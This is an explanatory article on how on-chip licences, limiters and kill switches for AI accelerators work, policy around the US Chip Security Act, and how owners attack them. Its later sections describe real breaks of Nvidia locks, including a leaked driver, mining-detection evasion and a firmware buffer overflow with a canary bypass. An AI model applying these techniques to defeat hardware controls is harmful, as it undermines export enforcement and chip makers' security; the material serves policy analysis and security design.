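# Tamper resistance of on-chip licences and locks in AI accelerators

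## What a chip lock is, and who tries to remove it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. An on-chip lock is any mechanism in the chip's silicon or firmware that withholds some or all of its functions from its owner. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip's own small control processors, underneath anything the owner installs. A company that owns a chip might want to remove the lock to get full speed on work the maker chose to slow, or to keep using the chip after a permission has lapsed. Tamper resistance is how hard the lock is for the company to remove, given that it holds the chip and can do what it likes with it.

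Locks like this are common in consumer goods. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites examples including the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and the hardware security module that many multiplayer games rely on to stop cheating. The newer idea is that governments should be involved in the locks on data-centre chips, and that those locks should withstand buyers with the money, laboratories and motive to remove them.

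### Kinds of lock

In the simplest kind of lock, the maker disables a feature at the factory. It switches off some circuits on part of a production run and sells those chips for less, or in a market where regulators allow only the slower version. The lock doesn't depend on a licence that has to be renewed, so there is no licence message to forge. To restore the feature, the owner has to undo a physical change or make the chip's firmware ignore it.

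A limiter leaves every circuit working but restricts particular uses. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI accelerators, put one into consumer graphics cards in 2021 to make them unattractive to cryptocurrency miners. This kind of limiter must recognise the unwanted work as it runs, so the owner can evade it without tampering by disguising the work. How well recognition would work for AI is unclear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reported classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. However, nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. A cruder limiter would cap the speed of the links between chips so that a buyer could not connect enough of them to train a leading model. One proposal in Ansari's survey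 would keep that traffic below 1 gigabyte per second outside a pre-authorised group of chips. No chip on the market has such a cap.

Other locks depend on a licence, a digitally signed message that allows one particular chip a stated amount of use. When that amount runs out, the chip slows or stops until a new licence arrives. CNAS proposed a dedicated security module on each data-centre chip that would tie its operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which unlocks features built into the customer's processor. Under offline licensing, a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence runs out drops to 1% of its performance, even without a network connection.

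An off-switch stops the chip altogether, either on command or by default. An owner can block a stop command by unplugging the network cable, but doing so trips a dead-man's switch, which halts the chip when approvals stop coming. Most serious proposals for AI chips use a dead-man's switch. Ansari judged that both these off-switches and hardware-enforced licences were technically plausible but still lacked working prototypes.

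The last mechanism is the location check, in which the chip answers timed challenges from distant servers and so shows roughly where it is. This becomes a lock only when something restricts the chip based on the result, as in proposals to disable a chip whose location nobody can verify. Policy discussions often fail to distinguish the check from the lock.

### What happens when the chip starts

Most of these locks share a few parts, which are easiest to understand in the order a chip uses them at start-up.

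When the chip powers on, a small control processor runs a short program that was fixed in the silicon at the factory and cannot be changed afterwards. This program and the keys stored beside it are the chip's root of trust, the part whose correctness everything else relies on. The program first loads the firmware, which usually sits in rewritable memory on the circuit board, where the owner can alter it. The program therefore needs a way to tell the maker's firmware from an altered version.

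A chip uses a digital signature to check that its firmware comes from its maker. The maker holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and puts the matching public key into every chip. Signing uses the private key to produce a short string of digits from a file. Verification uses the public key to check whether that string is valid for the file. If the owner changes a single bit of the file, the check fails, and nobody has a practical method for working out the private key from the public one. Quantum computers may eventually make this possible for the common signature schemes, which Ansari lists as a long-term threat. In secure boot, the chip does this check every time it starts and runs only firmware that its maker signed.

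If an owner replaces the chip's public key with their own, the chip will accept firmware that the owner has signed. Makers therefore put the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in read-only memory or in fuses, which are on-chip bits that can be written once and never reset. Reading the key out of the chip doesn't help an owner, since the key isn't secret.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator that comes up repeatedly in this literature, works this way. Ansari, drawing on RAND's account, describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, secure boot that verifies signed firmware, and attestation, in which the chip sends a remote verifier a signed report of its identity and state. Attestation requires the chip to have its own private key, and this one does have to stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could forge reports in that chip's name.

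A valid signature shows who made a file, but it doesn't show that the file is free of mistakes. If the maker finds a flaw in version 5 of its firmware that lets owners past the lock, it can issue version 6, but version 5 still carries a genuine signature, so an owner could go back to it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter, usually in fuses. Version 6 blows a fuse when it first runs, and from then on the start-up program refuses anything older. An owner who wants to keep version 5 can avoid this by never installing version 6. CNAS's proposed module would address that by blocking the chip unless its firmware is up to date. For this to work, something from outside the chip, such as the next licence, has to carry the current version number.

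Licences also need protection against reuse. If a chip accepted any licence with a valid signature, the owner could save one and load it again every month. The usual safeguard is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a fresh random number, the issuer includes it in the licence, and the chip rejects any licence with a different number.

### The owner as attacker

The person attacking an on-chip lock is the one running the machine. Ordinary computer security is designed on the assumption that the owner will help keep remote hackers out by installing patches, reading the logs and calling for help. CNAS calls anybody who tries to get round a mechanism an "adversary", and notes that this may just be a company evading a regulation.

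Such an owner controls the chip's power supply, cooling and network connection, and decides whether to install patches. The owner may have no time limit, and nobody to hide from unless inspectors come. An owner with a thousand chips can sacrifice twenty to learn how they work. The defender's one advantage is that the owner needs working chips at the end, usually many of them, whereas a spy who only wants a secret out of a chip can destroy it in the process.

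CNAS wrote that commercial versions of the relevant technologies typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. According to the RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features are meant for cloud customers who share hardware and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Ansari sorts possible attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. The commercial actor is a firm that wants to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. Its realistic attacks are mostly logical, targeting code and design rather than the silicon. The firm might modify the firmware where secure boot is weak, rearrange its workloads to get past a classifier, or exploit a mistake in the licence-checking code. Ansari thinks that signed firmware, a hardware root of trust and properly enforced secure boot can in principle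 defend against all of these attacks, and some form of each is already on high-end accelerators.

Secure boot may give less protection than it appears to, because it can contain an exploitable mistake. Someone who finds a flaw in one chip's firmware can use it in a logical attack on every chip running the same version, with almost no extra work for each one. This is a scalable attack. A per-chip attack needs skilled work or equipment for each chip, so it is harder to use on a warehouse full of accelerators.

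A well-resourced non-state group in a country whose authorities leave it alone can also attack chips physically, though only selected chips and not on an industrial scale. Ansari puts two kinds of attack within its reach. Side-channel attacks use unintended signals, such as power draw or timing, that reveal secrets. By recording the power a chip consumes while it computes with a key, an attacker can sometimes recover the key, and the tools are on general sale. Fault injection briefly disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or circuits so that it makes an error useful to the attacker, such as accepting a licence it should reject or failing to reduce a usage counter. Smartcards and payment terminals have defences against both, but these take up circuit area and design effort, and Ansari doubts that the smallest proposed lock circuits have left room for them.

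A nation state's engineers can use semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories to remove a chip from its package, place fine probes on its internal wiring, alter individual circuits with a focused ion beam (a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale), or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and sees supply-chain compromise as the more serious danger, because a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage reaches an entire production run.

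The argument about scale holds for editing circuits but is weaker for reading them. If laboratory work on a single chip reveals a flaw in the start-up program, or a secret that every chip of that model shares, the expensive work is done only once, and the result can spread as easily as any software break. A firm with no laboratory can also use what a state laboratory or a university team has published or sold. Designers therefore have to consider what one opened chip would reveal about all the others, whoever opens it.

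CNAS had earlier classified the problem by setting rather than by attacker, as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It suggested that a tamper-evident chip, which shows lasting signs of alteration, could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Tamper evidence is a much less demanding requirement than preventing the owner from tampering, but it does not help if the owner refuses inspections.

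### Why governments want locks now

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules apply at the moment of sale. Ansari points out that they depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip afterwards and tell when it has passed through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. The chips also change hands several times, going from designer to server manufacturer to distributor to reseller before they reach a user.

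*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be one to two cutting-edge AI supercomputers' worth of computing power as of early 2026. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Estimates of the total come from statistical models that build on those cases, and they depend heavily on how much smuggling is assumed to be undetected. To show how wide the uncertainty is, Feldgoise gave the examples of 50% and 90% of smuggling being hidden, which would make the true total two or ten times the known amount. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some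 of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

A lock appeals to export officials because it would keep working after the sale. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, the issuer could decline to renew its licence. CNAS thought sellers could benefit too, because officials who could control individual chips might not need to ban exports to whole countries. CNAS estimated that development would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use.

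Congress is moving towards a quicker and milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had written the Act into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement negotiators needed to attach it to the final bill, and he agreed on 3 December. Maggie Eastland reported this for Bloomberg the next day, and people close to the talks told her the text had changed very little. As of 5 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it. Congress has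 passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass too.

The most recent official wording is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to require, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. Covered chips are, roughly, the export-controlled accelerators designed or marketed for data centres. The requirement does not apply to ordinary central processors, network switch chips or any chip inside the United States.

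The bill that senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 defines a chip security mechanism very broadly, as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Huizenga's June text adds examples to this definition. On-site audits or inventories count if they happen periodically at the buyer's approved address. Periodic attestations also count, meaning statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, not cryptographic attestations. The company must keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Ping-based location verification through a trusted server counts if it uses secure software or firmware. The Secretary may also accept any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

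Almost none of this is a lock in the sense defined above. A human auditor would satisfy the Act's definition of a mechanism, and so would firmware that only reports a location. The June text also provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The Act does not ban such mechanisms, and another clause leaves the Secretary's existing export-control powers untouched. The one-year deadline also favours mechanisms that need no new silicon, because they must use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and nobody can design and ship a new chip in a year. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia will make its own monitoring software compulsory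 for specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States, although the company belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Tampering still matters to a scheme that only reports, since an owner who can alter the firmware can falsify the report. The June text lets Commerce require companies to notify it when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, including when there is evidence that someone has tried to disable or spoof the mechanism. The committee's March version made this notification mandatory, according to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who favours a stricter law, also noted that the 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, while the newer versions allow a year.

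The Secretary must assess possible improvements to the mechanisms and report to Congress within two years of enactment, then annually for three more years, and may afterwards require the improvements on exported chips. Each assessment must cover how susceptible the methods are to tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale.

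## Licences checked by firmware

A chip that only reports its location keeps working for whoever has it. Offline licensing addresses this by making the chip slow down or stop unless it receives a new licence. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed it in a CNAS report, and Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues proposed it in a RAND report. The US Commerce Department had asked for technical mechanisms to support its export controls.

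*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the three parts of RAND's scheme: a licence, a meter that tracks how much the owner uses the chip, and a throttle that limits the chip when there is no valid licence. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttle could limit everything or only one capability, such as memory transfers. If performance were cut to 1% of normal, as RAND suggests, a hundred unlicensed chips would do the work of one licensed chip.

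CNAS wanted a hardened security module on future chips, but thought firmware updates could carry an early version of the licence in the meantime, for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) turned that stopgap into a detailed design. Petrie wanted something chipmakers could deliver within a year, ideally to chips they had already sold. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He thought the job was probably simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing.

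### From licence to halt

Petrie's licence is a small file that gives the number of clock cycles allowed, the chip it is for, and a licence ID. The regulator signs the file with its private key. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose to meter cycles because they follow running time closely and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could also compare them to detect tampering. Cycles are a crude measure of what the owner is doing, but Petrie aimed only to switch chips on or off.

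After secure boot, the firmware looks in local memory for a licence and makes four checks:

- The device ID in the licence matches the chip's own.
- The licence ID is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is reasonable, for example not a negative number.
- The signature is valid for the file under the regulator's public key.

The third check guards mainly against the issuer's mistakes, since an owner can't alter a signed number. It is still useful, because one part of a program can read a number as very large when another part stored it as negative. Petrie lists the signature check last, but a careful programmer would do it first, because until the signature has passed, the other fields could contain anything the owner put there.

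The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file. An owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate the maker's signature on the firmware, so secure boot would not run it.

If the licence passes, the chip records its ID as used, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing. Recording the ID at the start prevents an owner from switching the chip off shortly before the allowance runs out and using the same licence again.

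Licensing never requires the chip to be online. The owner can fetch licences on another computer and carry them into a data centre with no outside connection. The chip can store several licences in advance to avoid interruptions.

The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, about the speed of a data-centre accelerator, it lasts about 6.8 days. A country with 100,000 licensed chips would need about 5.4 million such licences a year, or roughly ten a minute. One computer could easily sign that many, but deciding which owners should get them would take far more effort.

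### Remembering which licences are spent

The licence ID prevents reuse only if the chip's record of used licences is kept in storage that survives a loss of power and that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because someone who holds the board can usually write to it. Signing the record stops crude edits, but an owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, and the old record would still have a valid signature. This is a replay attack, like loading an old licence, but with an old copy of the chip's record.

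Petrie preferred to keep the record in fuses, using the same kind of counter that provides rollback protection. The design already depends on that counter, so this adds no new weak point, but it limits how many licences the chip can accept. A blown fuse can't be reset, so the chip has to blow at least one to record each new licence. A chip with 64 spare fuses can therefore accept at most 64 licences, however the designer encodes the count. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

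Spread over five years, 64 licences come to one every 28.5 days, each worth about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Licences of the size in Petrie's example would use up all 64 fuses in just over 14 months, after which the chip could not accept a licence from anyone.

Restarts make the fuse shortage worse. The chip loses any unused balance on its meter when it loses power, so each start requires a new licence and uses another fuse. Keeping the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't, which the design was meant to avoid. The figures below assume one fuse per licence.

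| Spare fuses | Licence length needed to last five years without restarts | Life of the chip if it restarts every week |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 114 days | 16 weeks |
| 64 | 28.5 days | 64 weeks |
| 256 | 7.1 days | 256 weeks, or 4.9 years |

Operators could schedule maintenance for the last day of a licence, but crashes and power cuts can happen at any time. The regulator could instead issue a few longer licences, but refusing a new licence would then take longer to have any effect. A regulator that discovered a diverted chip at a random moment in a four-week licence would wait two weeks on average for it to stop, and longer if the owner had another licence in reserve.

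Petrie also described a version for chips that have no spare secure memory. At start-up, the chip generates a usage request containing random data. The owner passes the request to the regulator, whose system signs it immediately if the chip is on an approved list. The owner then returns the signed approval to the chip, which works for a set number of operations before it needs another approval. The random data acts as a nonce, so an old approval cannot be reused.

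In this version nothing has to survive a power cut, so a restart uses up no fuses. Owners can't save up approvals, because the regulator can't approve a request that the chip hasn't yet made. But a data centre with 10,000 chips that lost power would need 10,000 approvals before it was fully running again, and a failure at the regulator would leave the chips idle. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing deployed AI agents, adopts the opposite rule for its licences: "Nothing at inference time may depend on reaching the governance layer." Automatic approval also requires a networked machine that can use the regulator's private key at any hour, whereas a regulator that issued licences in monthly batches could leave the key disconnected for the rest of the month. An owner who could make the chip repeat a random number could also reuse an old approval.

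### Other ways round the lock

The most direct attack is to run different firmware. Secure boot keeps out firmware that the owner has altered. Older versions are harder to block, because every version the maker released before the licensing update has a genuine signature and no licence check. To block them on new chips, the maker can raise the rollback counter at the factory. On a chip already in use, the owner has to install the update, raise the counter, and then show with an attestation report that it has done both.

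Petrie suggested that governments compel owners to update, or make updating a condition for easy approval of future purchases. Makers could also tie it to the warranty. These measures should work on a cloud company that expects to buy more chips. They would do little about a chip that a smuggler has already delivered, because its owner has no warranty to lose and doesn't plan to apply to the Commerce Department for approval. A firmware update can therefore cover old chips quite quickly if their owners cooperate, but these aren't the chips that officials most want to disable.

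After the changeover, every serious bug creates a similar problem, because an owner can keep a flawed release by never installing its successor. Petrie accepted that owners could exploit such a release indefinitely. Refusing licences to chips with out-of-date firmware would push most owners to update, but if the flaw let a chip skip the licence check, an owner who already knew how to exploit it might not need another licence. CNAS's separate security module handles this better because the code that enforces updates is separate from the flawed code, unless the flaw is in the module itself.

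An owner can't copy one licence on to many chips and have it work, as long as each chip has a device ID that the owner can't change. A chip that has no ID could generate a random one and store it in secure memory. The owner must be able to read the ID to apply for licences, which does no harm because the ID isn't a secret.

However, an ID identifies the chip, not the person holding it. Petrie pointed out that smugglers would have to make false licence applications. That is an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one for people who already run front companies to buy the chips. For chips without a network connection, he wrote, the application could be as simple as an email listing device IDs. If the regulator made a surprise inspection and found the chips missing, it could stop issuing licences for them.

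Owners could also interfere with the meter, for example by tampering with the wires that carry its signals. The usual defence, which Petrie took from RAND, is to compare several readings. A mismatch must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current licence, or the owner could keep trying. Losing a licence is harsh for an honest owner with a faulty sensor, particularly when the replacement licence uses up a fuse. Petrie admitted that meter tampering is difficult to prevent in general.

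H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, so a maker would have many measurements to compare. But Ansari rated reusing these counters as the weakest of three metering designs against a determined opponent. Engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them.

Even an accurate meter can limit use only if the firmware compares its reading with the allowance. If the firmware did this only when a new job began, one very long job could exceed the allowance without being checked again. Petrie proposed tying the comparison to an operation that the chip must perform often and that is hard to disable. The choice of operation depends on details of the chip that its maker keeps private.

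Petrie said least about how to protect the mechanism that halts the chip, writing only that the defences would depend on the implementation. If an owner can disable that mechanism, the signatures and fuses make no difference. Chip makers already know how to build one kind of halt, because secure boot prevents a chip from starting if its firmware fails the check. A licence lock could use the same mechanism at start-up, but an owner could then avoid further checks for years by leaving the chip running. Stopping a chip in the middle of its work needs a new mechanism. In a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie concedes that firmware-based locks "could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks targeting single points of failure", and the decision to halt looks like one such point.

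An owner who expects trouble can stockpile licences without any tampering, by applying early and saving them. Because Petrie's licence counts cycles and carries no date, a saved one never expires. A chip with one four-week licence running and two in reserve could work for twelve more weeks after the regulator stopped issuing licences, or for twenty-four at half the clock speed. This matters most if licences are meant to provide an emergency stop. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would halt the training of models above a set amount of computation. The pause would begin only once stockpiled licences ran out.

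Petrie's remedy was to require an attestation report showing that a chip has used its earlier licences before the regulator grants more. This limits the reserve of unused licences but does not eliminate it. *Resourced Authority* puts a time window in the licence, so that unused licences would expire. This requires the chip to have a reliable clock, but the owner controls the chip's power supply and network connection. If the owner could stop the clock or set it back, an old licence would still work.

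### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could write valid licences for every chip in the scheme. Petrie suggested requiring each licence to have signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

The fraction of regulators who must sign a licence determines how hard it is to forge one and how hard it is to block one. If there are *n* regulators and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge a licence, and *n* − *k* + 1 regulators acting together can block one. With three regulators and a requirement of two signatures, forging takes two stolen keys and blocking takes two refusals. If all three must sign, forging takes three keys, but any one regulator can shut down every chip in the scheme, and so can an accident that destroys one regulator's key. With six regulators and a two-thirds rule, forging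 takes four keys and blocking takes three refusals.

*Resourced Authority* treats control of the signing key as authority over the chips, and it mentions a threshold of representatives, a regulator or an escrow holder as possible custodians. Governments would probably agree. Ansari thought the main objection to remote disablement was political, because many states would not accept hardware that a single foreign authority could turn off. Petrie and colleagues later proposed requiring approval from all or most of a defined set of governments. Ansari classed such shared control as speculative for training runs, because nobody had built a prototype or settled how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them doesn't respond.

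Splitting the regulators' key does not protect the key that the maker uses to sign firmware. The firmware contains the regulators' public keys, so anyone who holds the maker's key can sign a version with different public keys, or one that never checks for a licence, and every chip will accept it. According to Petrie, this could happen if someone stole the key or persuaded an employee of the maker to plant a backdoor. Even if four governments each guarded a share of the licence key perfectly, they would still depend on one company's internal security. To remove that dependence, the start-up check would also have to require the regulators' signatures on the firmware. On many chips, this would mean changing a program that is fixed in silicon, which a firmware update cannot do.

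If a regulator's key were stolen, the maker could issue firmware with a new key and raise the rollback counter. Law-abiding owners would install the update, but an owner with forged licences would have a strong incentive not to.

A ceiling fixed in hardware would limit the damage from forged licences. In *Resourced Authority*, a layer on the accelerator enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed, whoever signed it. Someone who stole the signing key could still issue one licence after another, unless the ceiling also applied to the chip's total use.

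Petrie didn't want chip makers to decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in avoiding the bad publicity of refusing one. He thought they could distribute licences that a regulator had already signed, since they have the servers to do it. He also wanted outside researchers to test the firmware, with rewards for anyone who reported a flaw privately.

### What exists so far

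Petrie considered the H100 the most promising candidate, but noted that public documentation on AI chip security was limited. In its March 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip, Nvidia describes secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. A component that Nvidia calls the CEC checks the memory holding the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start from it. Rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the minimum version number, so Petrie inferred that the H100 has secure permanent memory, the other feature he considered essential. He also told Transformer, for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2026), that Nvidia's documentation shows a key embedded in its processors that could support location tracking.

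Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free, so nobody outside Nvidia can say which row of the table above applies to an H100, or whether the design would have to fall back on approval at start-up. He also did not know whether the chip's attestation report includes the rollback counter, but hoped Nvidia could add it if not. The passage he quotes covers how firmware is loaded, but not whether running firmware could meter the chip reliably or stop it in a way the owner couldn't undo.

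No maker is known to have shipped licensing firmware for an AI accelerator, more than two and a half years after Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months. The nearest commercial product is still Intel On Demand, which customers choose to buy. Nvidia is requiring some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026), and Nvidia announced no licence or lock with it. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), a November column, found no widely documented case of a company acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation.

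In 2025 Nvidia opposed the idea outright, calling kill switches permanent flaws and a gift to hackers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). The objection applies best to a chip that obeys a remote stop command, because a hacker could steal the means of sending it. Petrie's chips have no such command and stop only when licences fail to arrive, so a hacker would have to block renewals until the reserves ran out. The start-up version is more vulnerable, because an attack on the regulator's server would immediately affect every chip that had to restart.

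Even campaigners for the Chip Security Act disown kill switches. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the Act's critics, says the Act explicitly forbids them. That overstates the June text, which only declines to require them, but it shows how little support there is for a licence lock in the current legislation. Researchers have asked for a different incentive. In a follow-up to its original report, CNAS (2024) recommended direct funding for research and asked the Commerce Department to name security features that would protect chips from new export restrictions if makers installed them.

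The closest recent prototype comes from embedded computing. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate between a small accelerator and the software that operates it, built on a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its complete list of settings along with a sequence number. The gate decrypts and checks the whole job, accepts it only if its number is higher than any before, and marks the approval as used before releasing anything to the accelerator. In a test with a language model, the gate passed all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had changed or resent. It delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds.

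The gate applies the same rule as Petrie's licence ID, but to single jobs instead of weeks of use, and it suggests that checking approvals in hardware need not slow the accelerator much. However, El-Hadedy was defending against faulty or hostile software and assumed that someone trustworthy controls the machine. A reset clears the gate's record of past jobs, so the scheme depends on keeping untrusted software away from the reset. It does not cover physical attacks or fault injection. The owner of an exported accelerator can reset it at will, which is why Petrie needed either fuses or a fresh request at every start. The gate also shares a secret key with the board that approves the jobs, and an owner who extracted that key could approve any job. Petrie's chips hold only the regulator's public key, which does not need to be secret.

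## How locks on graphics chips have been broken in software

No maker is known to have sold an AI accelerator with a licence lock, so the closest evidence of how one might be broken comes from graphics cards and the mining boards derived from them. Nvidia and AMD have both sold products with working circuits disabled, mostly so that a cheap product would not compete with an expensive one, and owners have found ways to re-enable them.

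Nearly all of these breaks were scalable attacks. A specialist may take months to find the weakness, but the result is a program that other owners only have to download.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that Nvidia could not supply enough to gamers. Mining meant repeatedly guessing the answer to a puzzle, and a card's hash rate was the number of guesses it made per second. The GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer card Nvidia released that February, had a limiter that roughly halved its hash rate when it detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining cards, called CMP. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* quotes the slogan for the two products, "GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine".

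Nvidia said at the time that the limiter would be hard to remove. The driver (the program an operating system uses to control the card), the chip and the card's firmware all authenticated one another, so altering only one of them would not be enough.

Within three weeks Nvidia had accidentally removed the limiter by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that still contained code for internal development. With this driver, some RTX 3060s mined at full speed. The driver was genuine, so the authentication worked as designed. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already made copies, and their cards still accepted it. In May the company started shipping revised RTX 3060s that needed a newer driver. This restored the limiter on the new cards but not on the old ones.

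Nvidia added the limiter to several other cards that spring, and on those cards miners worked on evading detection instead. The limiter distinguished mining from gaming by how a program behaved, so developers of mining software kept adjusting their programs until it reacted less strongly. By August 2021 they had recovered about 70% of the full hash rate, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later, and Nvidia removed the limiter in an ordinary driver update in October 2022.

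A lock that has to recognise a kind of work is weaker than one that is simply on or off. The miners changed only their own programs, so Nvidia's protection of the driver and the firmware did not matter. They could see from the hash rate on the screen whether a change had worked, and a failed attempt had no consequences. Partial success also helped, since going from 50% to 70% of full speed raised a miner's output by 40%. Nvidia could not make the detection much stricter without slowing down games for the customers it was trying to please.

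An operator disguising AI training would have most of the advantages the miners had, since training speed is as easy to measure as mining speed. Disguise is useless against a licence lock, which is either on or off, so the owner has to find a flaw in the lock. But an on/off lock can also fail more completely, because one flaw in the code that enforces it can unlock everything at once, whereas the miners took more than a year to get from half speed to full speed.

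### A mining card with an A100 inside

In 2021 Nvidia launched the CMP 170HX, a mining card that used the same silicon as the A100, then its best data-centre accelerator. Nvidia made the card from chips that had not met the A100's quality standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, and it launched at $4,300. Ethereum mining mainly needs fast memory, so Nvidia kept the memory fast and restricted almost everything else. Owners could use only 8 or 10 gigabytes (GB) of memory, although the package contained several times as much. Common 32-bit arithmetic ran at about 2% of the A100's speed, and the link to the host computer was extremely slow.

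Owners got round part of this the way the miners had, by changing the work and leaving the lock alone. The arithmetic limit applied to an instruction called the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, and which AI software uses constantly. Separate multiplication and addition instructions still ran at normal speed, so an owner could rewrite a program to use those instead. The reviewer niconiconi published a workaround for the performance lock in *All GB/s without FLOPS*. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested programs rewritten in this way and measured more than 15 times the locked speed in 32-bit arithmetic. That was roughly half of the card's full speed, because the chip now needed two steps instead of one.

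In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which showed how to remove the lock itself. The lock had three layers. Fuses recorded what the card was allowed to do. Firmware on a small security coprocessor, which Nvidia calls Falcon, read the fuses and applied the limits. Digital signatures ensured that only Nvidia's own code could run on the coprocessor with full privileges.

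Pry's flaw was in Nvidia's own signed code. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) describes a routine that copied data from the host computer into the coprocessor's memory without checking that the data would fit. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let whoever had supplied the data control what the coprocessor did next. A standard safeguard against this kind of flaw, called a buffer overflow, is to keep a known value, or canary, next to the sensitive data and halt the program if the value changes. On Falcon, the same overflow could also reach the reference copy of the canary, so an attacker could make the check pass.

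The flaw had been hard to see because a separate piece of hardware does the copying, and the tools that programmers use to search for unsafe copies did not recognise this as a copy. Nvidia also encrypts this firmware, which keeps most outsiders from reading it, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that the discovery came after Nvidia published a debugging version encrypted with a test key that was already public. This was the second time, after driver 470.05, that a development build helped owners get past one of Nvidia's locks. Once researchers had the code, they could simulate the coprocessor exactly on an ordinary computer, because it does one thing at a time and always does it the same way.

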